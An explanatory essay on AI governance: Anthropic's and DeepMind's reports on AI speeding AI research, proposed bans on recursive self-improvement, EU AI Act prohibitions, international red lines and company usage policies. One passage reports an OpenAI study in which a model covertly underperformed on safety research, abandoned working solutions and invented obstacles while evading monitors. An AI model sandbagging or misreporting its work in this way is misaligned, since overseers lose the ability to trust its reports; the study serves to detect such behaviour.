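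In August 2026, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the figures in Anthropic's private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models.

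Anthropic changed its position in just over two weeks. In its first securities filing, on 26 October, it said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

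Allowing expectations to count is sensible, because test scores show a faster trend only after the research behind it has happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to examine than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

The threshold does not require Anthropic to stop using AI for research. The company plans ambitious security projects, more thorough tests of its models' behaviour, and reports reviewed by an outside expert. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. These measures make this use of AI safer. In the policy, Anthropic recommends stricter standards for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

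### A different answer from Google

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to more computing power and organisational investment.

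AI can therefore do most of a company's typing without changing the pace of its research much. The two companies' models may also differ. *My picture of the present in AI* had guessed that DeepMind would get a much smaller speed-up than its rivals because its models were worse at coding, AI research and working as agents.

In an interview published on 29 November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed since the October report, or he may have been using the term loosely for any help from AI. An interview is weaker evidence than a set of measurements, but the October figures are no longer conclusive for DeepMind.

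### Could the same use make AI safe?

One argument for automating safety research is that it could help safety work keep up as AI speeds up the development of new models. If AI halves the time between models while people do all the safety work by hand, the safety team has half as long to study each one. Using AI for safety research as well could make up for some of the lost time. It could search for inputs that make a model misbehave, read millions of lines of logs, or test many explanations for a strange result. People can check some of this work easily. For example, if an AI finds a question that makes a model lie, a researcher can ask the model the same question and see whether it lies.

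A company that stopped using AI to build better AI might also end up studying its rivals' much stronger models with slower tools. This is the best argument against treating all automated AI research as one forbidden use.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI good enough to help would already need to be aligned. Supporters can reply that no single system has to solve the whole problem. People could start with a modest model they have good reason to trust, use it to help check a slightly stronger one, and then use that one to check the next. This works if AI becomes useful for safety research well before it can deceive its supervisors, and if small errors don't build up.

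*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a reason to be less confident in that answer. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. The company then gave it matched coding tasks, described as safety research in one version and as *capabilities research* (work to make models more able) in the other. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

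The matched tasks make lack of ability an unlikely explanation. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks the model arguably should have openly refused many of these tasks. So the model may have been trying to avoid doing harm, and the result doesn't show that it wanted to keep AI unsafe. But a researcher needs to know when an assistant has stopped trying, whatever its motive, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

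Such a shortfall is hard to notice partly because the model fails most items anyway. Out of 100 graded items, it would fail about 84 in the capabilities version and 90 in the safety version, and most of those 90 failures would probably be honest. A researcher might conclude that a promising safety method doesn't work and drop it. Showing that a failed experiment should have succeeded takes much more effort than checking a successful one by repeating it.

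Companies can still use AI for safety research, since a model that completes 10 percent of the items contributes something. They could give the same task to several models, describe it in different ways and compare the results, which is how OpenAI measured the gap. But if AI does much of the work of deciding whether AI is safe, people need better evidence than its own reports. Anthropic recommends that at this threshold developers consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

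Allowing safety research while forbidding the rest would also be difficult. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is working towards an AI researcher by March 2028 that could advance both alignment and deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Both kinds of research involve training models, running experiments and reading the results. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product and research assistant.

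### Who wants a limit

In September 2026, US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). That ban would target one way of building superintelligence and could leave developers free to improve their models by other means.

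The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement instead. In a speech on 30 November, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

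An agreement on human control would probably allow most of what METR saw at Anthropic, where people still directed the research. That work comes closer to crossing a red line that scientists proposed in Beijing, against AI improving itself without human approval. Casar's ban could prohibit much more, depending on its wording.

In a 12 September essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to "slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported the call, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it. A company could slow down without giving up any particular use, for example by training fewer large models. It could also give up automated research and partly make up for the loss by buying more computing power.

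Anthropic's business plan conflicts with its chief executive's essay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's first securities filing as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of that plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more sceptical about where the loop leads. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They also expect the pace of change in people and organisations to determine how quickly AI affects the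 world, and they want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

If they are right, a doubling in test scores is less alarming. METR's own caveat about easily graded tasks supports their view, and a hospital or ministry will not reorganise twice as fast because a laboratory's index is rising twice as fast. Their argument is less reassuring about dangers that can arise without wide adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test, before any organisation had to change how it worked. The next model in a loop would likewise be used first inside the company that built it, where staff are already used to delegating to AI.

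Others have become more worried. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks, had expected a much smaller speed-up in 2026 and told readers he had been seriously wrong. Rodriguez also reports that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris now sees about a one in three chance that a company builds superintelligence within a year, and thinks AI would then probably take over. These are informed guesses, and both men are reacting to a report whose best evidence is secret. Even a much smaller chance would justify giving up a lot for a limit that worked.

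### Could anyone write the ban?

A ban has to specify which tasks it forbids. The table shows how three possible rules would apply to five tasks. The first rule forbids any use of AI to help build better AI. The second forbids only AI that builds its successor without human involvement. The third requires a person to approve the most important steps, such as large training runs and changes to what a new model learns.

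| Task | No AI help | No building without people | Approval of key steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a programmer's code | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Filtering training data | Forbidden | Allowed | Needs approval for a major new model |
| Designing a chip | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| Running experiments that staff chose | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed within agreed limits |
| Starting a large training run alone | Forbidden | Allowed if people do other steps | Forbidden |

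Code completion is the hardest case for the broad rule. A tool that finishes a programmer's line of code works the same way in payroll software as in software that trains a model. A company could turn it off only for the training software, but the rule would still affect nearly every hour of its engineers' day. At DeepMind, it would forbid the way the company writes most of its code, even though DeepMind reported no significant speed-up from code completion. A rule that exempted all assistance would allow too much, because METR thinks assistance sped up Anthropic.

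Data filters determine what the next model learns, so they are part of building it. They can make that model safer by removing instructions for making nerve gas, or more capable by removing badly written text, and a company may well use the same program for both. Forbidding AI filters would leave people to read the text themselves, and modern training datasets are too large for that.

A better chip speeds up AI of every kind, but its designers may work for a company that trains no advanced models, and the chip might also be used for weather forecasting. Designing and manufacturing a new chip takes much longer than changing a training program, so a feedback loop in which AI helps design better chips for AI would be slower. A lawmaker could reasonably leave chip design out of a ban at first, unless the ban was meant to stop every way that AI improves AI.

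The narrow rule would be clear in an obvious case, but companies could easily avoid it in others. For example, a company could have one employee press a button before each training run and truthfully say that a person was involved.

A law could limit the overall pace of progress instead of specific tasks, using something like Anthropic's threshold to require a pause when AI doubles that pace. This would avoid arguments about code completion, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 shows how hard the pace is to measure, even with access to internal data. A regulator would have trouble penalising a company for going 2.1 times as fast when the true figure might be 1.5. The company would also have passed the limit before the evidence was complete, unless the law counted forecasts too.

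The approval rule is the most practical of the three. It resembles the line Boaz Barak drew at large training runs with little supervision. An inspector could compare a company's training runs with its records of who approved them. Approval would be a real check only if the person understood the request and had time to refuse it, which becomes less likely if agents produce ten days' work every day. The rule also does little to slow the loop, because people could approve each step quickly and in good faith.

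Taking AI out of research entirely would slow it much more. If METR's estimate of 80 percent is right, and the causes simply add together, Anthropic without AI's help would progress at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice. Lawmakers who wanted part of that reduction could cap the computing power a company uses to run AI agents for research. No one would have to classify every task, and METR's access to Anthropic's spending on agents suggests that companies already keep the records an inspector would need. But the cap would have to fall as agents became more efficient, or the same computing power would produce more and more research. The cap would also restrict agents doing safety research unless the law exempted them, and an exemption would give companies a reason to label as much of their research as possible "safety research".

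## How do laws and proposed treaties define forbidden uses?

Most laws that restrict AI classify tasks, which regulators would not need to do under a cap on computing power. The EU's AI Act has forbidden eight practices since February 2025 and two more since 2 December 2026. The table summarises the first eight from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) and the last two from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

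| Practice | What Article 5 of the Act forbids | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal or deliberately deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | Lawful persuasion |
| Exploiting weakness | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same effects | Cases unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Social scoring | Scoring people's behaviour or character, then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion | Credit scoring that does neither |
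| Predicting crime | Rating someone's risk of offending from profiling or personality alone | Support for a human assessment based on facts about a crime |
| Face scraping | Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV for recognition databases | Looking for one suspect |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety reasons |
| Sorting by body data | Inferring race, politics, religion, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling lawfully acquired images |
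| Live identification | Identifying people remotely in public, in real time, for law enforcement | Searches for certain victims, threats and suspects |
| Intimate images | Realistic intimate or sexual depictions of an identifiable person without explicit consent | Depictions with consent |
| Child sexual abuse material | Generating or altering it | Cases with a defence in national law |

Most of these entries forbid a technique only when it is used for a certain purpose, in a certain setting or with a certain result. A regulator has to show that every condition is met, which protects harmless products but gives a company several points to contest.

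The EU's AI Act exempts military, defence and national security uses, as well as purely personal ones. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not trials in real-world conditions. For example, the European Commission says a town that wants to try out face recognition on volunteers during carnival would have to follow the Act's rules for such systems or use one of the Act's special testing schemes.

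Article 5 also applies to general-purpose systems, even though nobody designed them for these practices. The Commission expects their developers to build in safeguards against prohibited uses they can foresee, and to exclude those uses in their contracts. But a developer may be unable to tell whether a customer is reading emotions in an office or a clinic. It then has to rely mainly on clear instructions, and to act if it learns of misuse. Article 5 also covers some behaviour by the system itself, so a company may not sell a chatbot that is reasonably likely to manipulate people into serious harm, even if no customer would ask for that.

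### Reading emotions at work and at school

The EU's ban on emotion recognition needs interpretation because lawmakers had two kinds of reason for it. They doubted the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and they worried about the power that employers have over workers and schools have over students. Better software could remove the scientific objection. The worry about power would still support a ban, since an accurate reading of an employee's resentment would give her boss even more power over her.

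The prohibition applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone sells the system, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system identifies or infers a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data.
3. It does this in a workplace or an educational institution.
4. No medical or safety reason applies.

*Biometric data* here means measurements of a person's body or movements, such as facial expressions, voice, heartbeat or typing rhythm. The wording of the ban doesn't mention such data, but the Commission takes the requirement from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. As a result, the ban covers software that infers an employee's anger from the way she hits the keys, but not software that infers it from the words she types. Language models have made the second kind cheap and easy for employers to use, although data protection law still applies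 to it.

The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly, but it doesn't treat detecting a visible expression as emotion recognition. Detecting a smile becomes emotion recognition only when the system concludes that the person is happy. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. A supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its employees are happy, though it might try to count their smiles instead. Physical states such as pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, so a system may warn a pilot who is getting drowsy. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but not to detect anxiety.

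"Workplace" includes shops, cars and video calls, and the rule protects volunteers, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. "Educational institution" covers public and private institutions for students of any age, and the rule also applies to admissions. The Commission treats the power to award certificates as typical of such institutions.

The medical exception covers only therapeutic use of devices that carry the EU's CE mark for medical products, so an employer can't justify general stress monitoring as a health measure. Even software meant to detect burnout or depression among staff remains illegal. But the exception allows a tool that helps an autistic student understand other people's feelings.

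The safety exception to this ban covers only the protection of life and health. A shop cannot use it to look for dishonest staff, since theft threatens only property. A chemical plant could monitor stress or lapses in concentration among people who handle dangerous substances, but it could not use the data to assess their performance. Any such use must be strictly necessary, which depends on whether a less intrusive method would work.

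A call centre may use software to detect anger in customers' voices, perhaps to help staff cope with furious callers, but not in employees' voices. The Commission would make an exception for training, provided that personnel managers never see the results and nobody's job is affected. A harder case is a manager who marks an employee down because her callers regularly get angrier than everyone else's. The ban doesn't seem to cover this, because the software has inferred nothing about the employee's own feelings, but it still gives the manager a new way to judge her.

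Under the EU's AI Act, a language-learning app that responds to a learner's emotions is legal for someone who chooses to use it at home, but illegal if a school requires students to use it. The software may do the same thing in both places, but the student can't easily refuse. The law is less clear when a teacher only recommends the app for homework, and a court might have to decide how strong a recommendation can be before it becomes a requirement. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

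The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the Act prohibits only some uses of emotion recognition. Other uses, such as in advertising, count as high-risk.

### The 2026 changes and the first attempts at enforcement

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the *digital omnibus*, a regulation meant mainly to simplify the rules. It left the original eight prohibitions in place and clarified "safety component", a term that had confused engineers. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), which covered the political deal in May, the high-risk rules for biometrics, education and employment will start on 2 December 2027. Until then, most of the requirements meant to make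 emotion recognition safer will not apply to its use outside work and school.

The two new bans, on intimate images and child sexual abuse material, followed an outcry after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, briefly let users make sexualised images of real people. Lawmakers had to decide how to treat general image generators, which can produce such pictures although nobody built them for that purpose.

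Their answer, set out by the European Union, applies different tests to providers and users. A provider (the company that puts a system on the market) breaks the law if it intends the system to make such images. It also breaks the law if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes. Filters, refusal training and monitoring for abuse can all count as safeguards. A person or organisation using the system breaks the law only by setting out to make the images.

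This is the closest Article 5 comes to regulating a capability. Lawmakers said they did not want to stop developers from building systems that can generate images, so the law allows a model that can make forbidden images as long as its provider reliably prevents it from doing so. The word "reliably" will probably cause disputes, because safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, and there is no numerical threshold for a sufficient reduction.

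There is little public evidence of enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement of the prohibitions had begun on 2 August 2026. It described a new complaints tool but no case against anyone. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems.

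On the first day of the new bans, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about apps that digitally undress people, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It made those requests under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Companies that breach the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, but neither announcement reported any fines, although the original eight bans had by then applied for 22 months.

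The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators the Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too short to test the new bans, but they can hardly work in countries that have no regulator to enforce them.

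### What twenty jurisdictions have forbidden

Other governments have mostly taken the same approach, forbidding certain uses of AI rather than certain capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* gives the most detailed picture. It covers official texts up to 30 July 2026, including laws, unpassed bills, strategies and guidance, from 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer, among them the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Its five researchers extracted each provision on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting from 101 relevant documents. They also recorded where they searched and found nothing, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction.

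The study excludes the United States, China, and all military and national security rules. It records what documents require but does not measure whether anyone complies.

Across all four subjects, only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, but prohibitions are binding more often. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome, such as a particular kind of harm. About half of the use prohibitions are binding, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. Roughly 40 to 50 percent of all the prohibitions are therefore binding, depending on the status of the 13 outcome prohibitions.

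Bans on uses of AI outnumber bans on capabilities by nearly four to one, which the researchers consider a weakness. Inspectors can test a model for a banned capability before its release, but they can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it, and often after the harm has occurred. For example, a regulator can't catch an employer using AI to read its staff's emotions until the employer has started doing so.

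Most enforcement happens after a forbidden use, but a use ban can also prevent one. The threat of a fine may deter an employer from buying software for a forbidden use. The EU also forbids selling some systems, so a regulator could remove a product built for a forbidden purpose before any employer uses it. A sales ban works much less well for a general-purpose model, because the seller can truthfully say that it has thousands of legal uses.

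Detection is a bigger gap. About 56 percent of the prohibitions do not specify how violations would be detected, and those that do often rely on the regulated company to monitor itself. The strictest rules omit detection most often. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 include no way to detect a violation, partly because many are in criminal laws or ethics charters that rely on complaints and ordinary policing.

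Few prohibitions cover the gravest dangers. The researchers found one about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and none about offensive hacking. Older laws on weapons and computer crime still apply, and secret or military rules might fill some of the gap. But diplomats drafting a treaty from existing national AI rules could draw on many rules about manipulation and surveillance and very few about catastrophic uses.

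### Three lists of red lines

Several groups have tried to fill gaps in national law by proposing international *red lines*, limits on AI that nobody may cross whatever the benefit. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, issued a list of five in Beijing in March 2024. Signers included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Under the list, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its power. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out by itself cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. Nor should any system be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

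The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. It focused more on getting an agreement than on dictating the terms. Its organisers later reported that their workshops had converged on six areas. The British prime minister's proposed compact on human control of AI would come in 2027 at the earliest, after the call's deadline.

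The Athens Roundtable, an annual conference, held a closed session in London on 4 December 2025 for 76 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and campaign groups in 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists the red lines that gained notable support there, though not all participants endorsed them.

| Subject | Beijing, 2024 | Global Call's six areas | Athens Roundtable, 2025 |
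|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Self-copying, self-improvement, seeking power, misleading overseers | Included | AI that rewrites itself as it runs, or coordinates in secret |
| CBRN weapons | Substantial help with design | Included | Any information that can assist malicious actors |
| Cyberattacks | Autonomous attacks with serious losses | Included | Secret communication, access to sensitive data |
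| Manipulation | Only of designers and regulators | Included | "Superhuman persuasion", encouraging self-harm |
| Children | Not listed | Included | Ability to generate sexual abuse material |
| Autonomous weapons | Not listed | Included | Attacks on people without meaningful human control |
| Infrastructure | Not listed | Treated as part of cyberattacks | AI may recommend actions but never execute them |
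| Rights and justice | Not listed | No separate area | AI deciding criminal sentences, political surveillance |

The Beijing list mostly concerns what AI might do on its own or help weapons makers do. The Athens list adds decisions that governments and companies make about people, which is closer to the EU's approach. Under the Athens rule on infrastructure, the power company that lets a model open and close circuits would have to put an engineer back in charge of every switch. A treaty's scope also affects how much existing law it could draw on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that 54 percent of the prohibitions it identified fit the Athens areas, compared with 43 percent for the Global Call's six. Much of the gap comes from the EU's rules on surveillance, although the campaign did give mass surveillance as an example of a possible red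 line.

The lists also switch between banning capabilities and banning behaviour, sometimes on the same subject. A model that can manage files and reach its own weights might already break a rule that no AI may be *able* to copy itself without approval, but it would break a rule against *doing* so only if it tried. The stricter rule lets inspectors act early, but it could rule out agents useful for ordinary computer work.

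Many of the key terms are undefined. The Beijing scientists did not specify how much power is "undue" or how large a loss is "serious". The Athens participants would keep a system off the market if it could shift beliefs on a scale that threatened the autonomy of "a large proportion of users", but they did not say how large.

Companies had pressed for measurable evidence of psychological harm before anyone acted. Several participants in Athens replied that such harm is often delayed and varies from person to person, so waiting for proof could mean never acting. Some participants wanted strict bans to protect children, while others feared that broad bans would restrict children's freedom of expression and leave them unprepared for a world full of AI.

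Participants found it hard to set a limit on AI self-improvement, since companies already use AI to improve AI and any threshold on a continuous process can look arbitrary. Some wanted to work through existing UN talks on autonomous weapons, but others worried that undemocratic states would block or weaken the result. Participants broadly agreed that building up rules through existing treaties, government purchasing and regulation was more realistic than waiting for one ambitious treaty. Many warned that red lines would be only symbolic without technical ways to verify them.

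### "Advising on weapons" and "meaningful uplift"

Almost everyone who lists forbidden uses of AI wants to keep it from helping people make weapons of mass destruction, but even this rule is hard to word.

A treaty that forbade AI from "advising on weapons" would block some valuable answers and allow some of the most dangerous ones. The ban would cover a doctor asking how to treat nerve gas poisoning and an arms inspector asking what equipment to look for. But someone planning a poison attack could get around it by asking about pumps, filters and solvents one at a time, without ever mentioning a weapon.

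The Athens wording, which covers any information "that can assist" malicious actors, would apply to more of the poisoner's questions. But chemistry textbooks can assist malicious actors too, so the rule, read literally, would stop a model from teaching much of university chemistry.

Other drafters prefer to forbid *meaningful uplift*, which is help that makes a dangerous task significantly easier than it would be without the AI. This definition excludes the textbook, because anyone can already read it. Testers can test for uplift by having one group attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with the AI and another group attempt it without. The second group's performance is the *human baseline* against which they measure the AI's contribution.

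If 4 of 100 novices succeed without the AI and 8 of 100 succeed with it, the success rate doubles, but 92 of the novices using the AI still fail. One regulator could call that increase meaningful because the number of successful attackers might double, while another might consider it too small to justify withdrawing a useful model. With groups of only 100, testers also couldn't be confident that the difference wasn't due to chance. They would need a larger trial, and they would still have to decide how much extra risk is acceptable.

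The choice of baseline matters just as much. Novices with a library card gain more from an AI than trained chemists do, and the measured gain for both is smaller if the comparison group may use a search engine. If that group may also use last year's AI models, each new model could pass because it adds only a little to what earlier ones offer, even as these small steps add up to a large danger. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet and no AI, would prevent this. However, it could also lead to a ban on a model whose help is already freely available from others, which would deprive users of the model and prevent little harm.

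Lawmakers have so far mostly avoided these choices. In the twenty-jurisdiction study, only the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and a description of the British AI Security Institute's methods call for testing uplift. None of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

### Should the law regulate uses or models?

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to directly regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He thought smaller, specialised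 models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He did not want to wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about actual risks.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a more general argument that March in *AI safety is not a model property*. They pointed out that a persuasive email may be marketing or part of a fraud, depending on who sends it and what its link does. The model writing the email doesn't have this information. Making it refuse would block honest users, while criminals could disguise their requests. They therefore wanted the main defences to be where this information is available, such as in the email services that filter out fraud.

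One argument for regulating AI models rather than their uses is that the regulator has fewer companies to watch. If 10,000 businesses build products on one model, the regulator can supervise its developer instead of all 10,000. Each product may be able to do whatever the model can do, so testing the model before release could prevent harm in all of them, including harm from uses that nobody had thought to forbid.

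Some harms also depend very little on context. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* gives the example of sexual images of children. A model's training data and safety training determine whether it can produce these images, which are abusive in any context.

Emotion recognition supports Narayanan and Kapoor better, because no laboratory test of call-centre software could show whether a manager will use it on customers or staff. Instructions for making a pathogen are a weaker example for them, since anyone who receives the instructions can pass them on and no regulator can take them back. That is a strong reason to test before release whether a model can provide such instructions, even though a vaccine researcher may have a good use for the same knowledge.

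Regulators usually choose which models to test by the amount of computing used in training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, and so needs extra safeguards, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. As developers find more efficient methods, a model below such a threshold can match older ones above it, which is a version of Newsom's objection. The tests are also weak, and developers often run them on their own models. Of the 136 testing provisions in the twenty-jurisdiction study, 90 involve self-assessment. Outside evaluators report that companies give them only days to examine a model.

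Bans on specific uses can work alongside rules for models, and the EU has both. Article 5 of its AI Act forbids certain practices, while separate rules require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Someone can use a model that passed its tests for a forbidden purpose, and a poorly tested model can harm a customer who uses it legally.

American states have moved in the same direction. A year after his veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom eventually accepted a rule based on the model. But the law mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

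New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It will require developers of large advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

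States have also forbidden particular uses. Texas bans developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime, so prosecutors must prove what a developer intended. A 2025 Illinois law forbids companies to offer AI therapy without a licensed professional, though therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling. The computer therapy terminals that Carl Sagan imagined would be illegal there. A general chatbot that people confide in, but that has never been presented as a therapist, is much harder to classify.

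## How do AI companies decide which requests to refuse?

Companies that run general chatbots have to decide what their models may do long before a court rules on whether a chatbot counts as a therapist. A company publishes a *usage policy*, which lists what customers may not do with its models, and trains each model to decline some requests. It may also filter requests, review suspicious accounts, and give only vetted users access to some abilities.

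A hospital's security staff and a thief might both ask a model, in exactly the same words, to look for security flaws in the software that holds the hospital's patient records. The AI company would like to help the staff and refuse the thief, but it cannot tell them apart at most steps of the search.

### What the policies forbid

OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). It released ChatGPT three weeks later. Since 20 November 2026, customers have needed advance approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence work, and for services that pass on direct access to OpenAI's models. Other customers have to follow the rules but don't need approval.

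Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, bans some uses for everyone and allows others under certain conditions. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. Meta attaches its policy for Llama 4, a 2025 model that anyone can download, to the model's licence. ScanCode LicenseDB, a collection of licence texts, has a copy of the policy.

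| Company | Cyber-security work | Political persuasion | Medical and legal decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Looking for flaws requires the system owner's permission; no malware | Forbids deception, such as fake endorsements | A qualified person must review advice to an individual, who must be told that AI was used |
| OpenAI | Forbids "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | Forbids campaign messages at scale, even honest ones | Tools that give others tailored advice need a licensed professional; automated high-stakes actions need human review |
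| Google | Forbids malware, phishing and disruption of services | Forbids misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive | Automated decisions that damage someone's rights need human supervision |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Forbids malicious code | Forbids disinformation | Forbids unlicensed practice of a profession |

The four companies take much the same approach to cyber-security. Anthropic's rules are the most detailed, and they allow the hospital's staff, but not the thief, to test the hospital's system. However, nothing in the request proves that the hospital has given permission.

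The companies differ most on political persuasion. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* lets a campaign use its models to draft a candidate's speech, but not to write emails for different groups of voters, even if a person reviews every email. OpenAI wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. Anthropic once banned all political content, but in 2025 it replaced the ban with limits on deceptive and disruptive uses, as Neowin reported. A campaign that openly sends twenty honest versions of a leaflet would break OpenAI's rule but probably not Anthropic's. OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce in one respect, because a company can more easily tell that a customer is producing thousands of messages than that the messages are lies.

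The latest version of OpenAI's policy changes its rule on professional advice. The earlier wording, which Databricks' copy of the policy preserves, forbade "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement. The new wording covers people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others, which makes it clearer that a patient may ask about her own symptoms. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a diagnosis before it reaches a patient. This works for a clinic that uses Claude, but it is less clear how it applies to a patient who asks Claude directly, with nobody to review the answer.

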